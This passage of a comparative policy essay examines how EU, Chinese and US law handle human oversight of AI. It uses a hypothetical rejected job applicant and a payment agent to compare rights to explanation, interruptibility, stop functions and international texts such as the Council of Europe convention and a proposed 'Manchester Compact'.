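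A public employer, such as a city council, would also have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it, describe how it carries out human oversight, and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Commission is taking comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Most private employers will not need to complete it.

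In Shanghai, applicant 140 can probably demand an explanation, but she might have no right to refuse the automated decision because the manager approved it. If she sues for damages, Article 69 makes the employer liable for harm from its unlawful handling of her data unless it proves that it was not at fault. She would still have to show that the breach harmed her, which is hard when 479 other people were also rejected.

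New York City's law clearly covers this ranking, because the manager relied on nothing else. Once the employer has published its bias audit and given notice, it can legally reject applicant 140 without anyone opening her file. She can ask what kinds of data the tool uses and where the employer got them, but not why the tool ranked her 140th.

In California, the applicant will be able to get an explanation within weeks. The manager read only the scores, which does not count as human involvement under the new privacy rules, so a business covered by them will have to explain the ranking if she asks. It often won't need to have anyone reconsider her application, because of the exceptions for hiring. If the manager had analysed each CV properly, the applicant would not be entitled to the explanation either.

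Only Colorado's 2024 text plainly gives applicant 140 an appeal with human review whether or not the manager read her CV. If the employer ignored her appeal, she could not sue under the Act herself, because only the state attorney general could enforce it. An employer in Denver would need to check whether the legislature has since changed the Act before relying on it.

### Shared language and shared engineering

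The wording of the three systems' rules has become more similar. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to reverse an output. China's Opinions on agents give users the final say, and its Supreme People's Court reserves rulings for judges. In the US, memorandum M-25-21 directs agencies to provide safeguards for human intervention. All four texts are less than five years old.

Engineers have gone further toward agreement than lawmakers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the results of a May 2026 meeting, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and the EU's AI Office, all in a personal capacity. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, two of which directly concern human control.

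Interruptibility means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. The developer should build the controls outside the agent's reasoning process. The organisation using the agent decides when to intervene, and whoever controls the environment where it runs is responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary.

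This would settle some questions that China's Opinions leave open. If the furniture company's agent paid a forged invoice, the company would decide what should trigger a halt, the developer would have to make the halt work, and the platform running the agent might have to help reverse the payment, though the bank might not be able to recover the money.

Because nobody can approve every step of a long task, the principle of human oversight is that people should decide at fixed points, chosen by how risky an action is and whether it can be reversed. The owner would approve the RMB 48,000 payment but not the draft of the payment order. If the agent proves reliable, the company can require fewer approvals.

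Casper and Mindermann also cite warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity about approval fatigue, in which users get so used to confirmation prompts that they stop reading them. Fewer prompts may help. But an agent that has paid 500 invoices correctly would then face the fewest checks when the first convincing forgery arrives, so the company would still want a payment limit.

The companion report concludes that both governance frameworks and technical practice are converging. Its evidence on technical practice is good. OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, and Amazon's tools for building agents offer a similar step. Huawei forbids agents on its operating system from disabling the "back" key, and a Chinese industry alliance has promised to alert users to critical operations. These companies had commercial reasons to adopt such controls regardless of the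 law, because customers want to be able to stop an agent.

The evidence of convergence in law is weaker. The companion report describes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as mandating circuit breakers and one-click control, but the Framework is soft law. The report also concludes from the EU, Chinese and Singaporean texts that controls must be architecturally independent of the agent. That requirement comes from Singapore's guidance and does not appear in Article 14. The report cites no equivalent US rule for either principle. The *Singapore Consensus* itself is "not a policy document", so it cannot supply the missing legal evidence.

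China has since replaced the Framework. Version 3.0, released on 14 September, updates the risk categories and adds new recommendations, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). A mandatory Chinese standard for agents would be much better evidence that duties are converging, and the committee behind the Framework is already drafting a basic specification for agent safety.

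Shared products could also bring the systems closer. A company that sells one ranking tool in Milan and New York has little reason to remove the override button from the American version. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect". It could spread Article 14's design features abroad once the duties start, as could an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42105. But these features would not give a New York manager more time to read CVs, because that depends on the employer.

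### International texts and the Manchester Compact

The treaty most relevant to applicant 140 is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024, and both the EU and the United States signed. Article 8 requires oversight suited to the context and the risks. Article 14 requires states to ensure that people affected by significant AI systems get enough information to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed.

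That wording would cover a ranking that a manager approved without reading the CVs. But the convention's duties fall on states, which must apply them in full only to public authorities and private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each state can choose other measures to address the risks. The convention also binds a signatory only if it ratifies, and US ratification seems unlikely under the Trump administration. China has not signed, so the convention can at most bring the US and EU systems closer together.

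All three have endorsed a more recent text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which G20 ministers adopted in Chapel Hill in September. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that it received full backing, including from China and Russia. Under the principles, governments should apply existing sector rules first, limit new rules to real gaps and preserve national sovereignty. The principles contain no clause on human oversight. In an accompanying statement, the ministers supported "human-centric adoption", which creates no duty.

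One of the principles could still help because it promotes standards based on performance and outcomes. A standard that measured how many wrong rankings managers correct would qualify, but governments would have to agree to write it.

Britain wants the G20 to go further. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

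- AI does what people want, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first guardrail resembles a stop function, though the proposal does not specify who must be able to step in or how quickly. Burnham's main concern is advanced AI that could improve itself without human direction. A government could comply with all four guardrails and still let an employer reject 480 people based on a score.

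Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Those details will matter more than the guardrails because they could include a test. Britain has no general AI law to offer as a model, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces such a law.

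Neither China, the EU nor the United States seems to have formally answered the proposal in its first week. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both Washington and Beijing, which their earlier positions suggest will be hard to get.

The US government objects to international AI rules in general. In February, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that it "totally" rejects global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). Before the Chapel Hill meeting, a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). When Burnham raised global rules at the United Nations later that month, Stan wrote in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) that President Trump rejects them.

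China sounds much closer to Britain. At talks with Trump in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). But a foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua that China supports the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, so Beijing could agree with the first guardrail and still prefer to negotiate it there.

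The EU was already seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU hoped the Democrats' midterm victory would improve its chances. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss the subject with Congress but said it would take time. The EU is the most likely of the three to support the Compact, although it has just postponed its own most detailed oversight duties.

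### Whom the rules protect and why

Scholars who compare the systems mostly stress their differences. In *Digital Empires* (2023), Bradford describes the American model as market-driven, the Chinese as state-driven and the European as rights-driven. These labels explain a good deal about the oversight rules. China's duty to promote "mainstream values" protects social order more than any individual user, the EU lists fundamental rights among the purposes of Article 14, and the US exemption for clinical software gives developers an incentive to make their products easy to review.

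The labels fit applicant 140's case less well. China's personal information law gives her an individual right that closely resembles the European one, and it may currently give her a stronger right to an explanation. California's definition of a human reviewer is stricter than anything in the GDPR's text. The US government uses M-25-21 mainly to make its own agencies accountable, which has little to do with markets.

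The Chinese scholar 辛艳艳 contrasts American procedural defence with Chinese protection of the user's wider relationships. This contrast is better supported for AI companions, though mainly because only China requires the provider to alert someone the user knows.

The rules also protect different people. In the EU, applicant 140 has rights even though she never used the ranking tool. China's Opinions on agents give the final say to the user, so the owner of the furniture company can stop a payment. That clause does not protect a supplier whose invoice the agent wrongly rejected. Under M-25-21, the agency decides when to switch a system off, and a person harmed by the system has no enforceable right to make the agency do so.

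The three systems differ more on military uses. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence, and the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence entirely. The US has a detailed directive that binds its own forces. China does not seem to have published an equivalent.

The US and China have nevertheless moved closer in their public statements. After the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, they agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After the November talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

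A commander who sends out an autonomous drone has been involved in launching the operation, even if the drone then chooses its own targets. On that reading, the agreement would not require the US to change its directive. Bessent's account also does not define a "major" operation, so smaller ones might not require human involvement.

### Which duties match

| Duty | EU | China | United States | How closely they match |
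|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an automated decision to the person affected | GDPR, Article 15 | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | California, from January 2027 | Closely, though the triggers differ |
| Offer protection against decisions made by software alone | GDPR, Article 22 | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | No general rule; California's opt-out has wide exceptions | Closely between the EU and China |
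| Give overseers training and power to intervene | AI Act, Article 26(2), from December 2027 | No duty for a company that only buys a tool | M-25-21, for federal agencies | Closely between EU deployers and US agencies |
| Respond when a companion app's user is suicidal | No specific duty in the AI Act | Human-like AI measures, Article 13 | California SB 243 | Closely on the first response, not on contacting someone |
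| Leave the final say to a person | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | Opinions on agents, point 6 | M-25-21 | In wording only |
| Stop a running system | AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | AI Safety Governance Framework | M-25-21; developers' own promises under SB 53 | In wording only |
| Keep military force under human control | Outside the AI Act | Joint statements with the US | Directive 3000.09 | In wording only |
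| Have two people confirm a face match | AI Act, Article 14(5) | None | None | No counterpart |
| Have a committee check user control before development | None | Ethics review measures | None | No counterpart |

The three systems' rules are most alike on individual decisions about people, for which European data protection law offered a model long before the current debate about AI. They differ most in the duties behind the phrases politicians quote most often, about final authority and the power to stop a system. This may be partly because an official can endorse human control in a speech without deciding who will pay for it.

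Some of the recent convergence in duties has come from requiring less of the organisations that use or supply AI. California's privacy regulator narrowed its rules to exclude technology that merely facilitates a human decision, which brought them closer to the GDPR's provision on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The CAC dropped the human takeover requirement from China's AI companion rules, which brought them closer to California's. The EU replaced its duty to ensure AI literacy with a duty to support it, which is closer to the American memorandum's instruction to plan for it.

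There is too little evidence to judge the three systems' results. New York's bias audits, China's campaign figures and Europe's fines do not show how often a person corrected a wrong ranking, so nobody can say whether applicant 140 would do better in Milan, Shanghai or New York.
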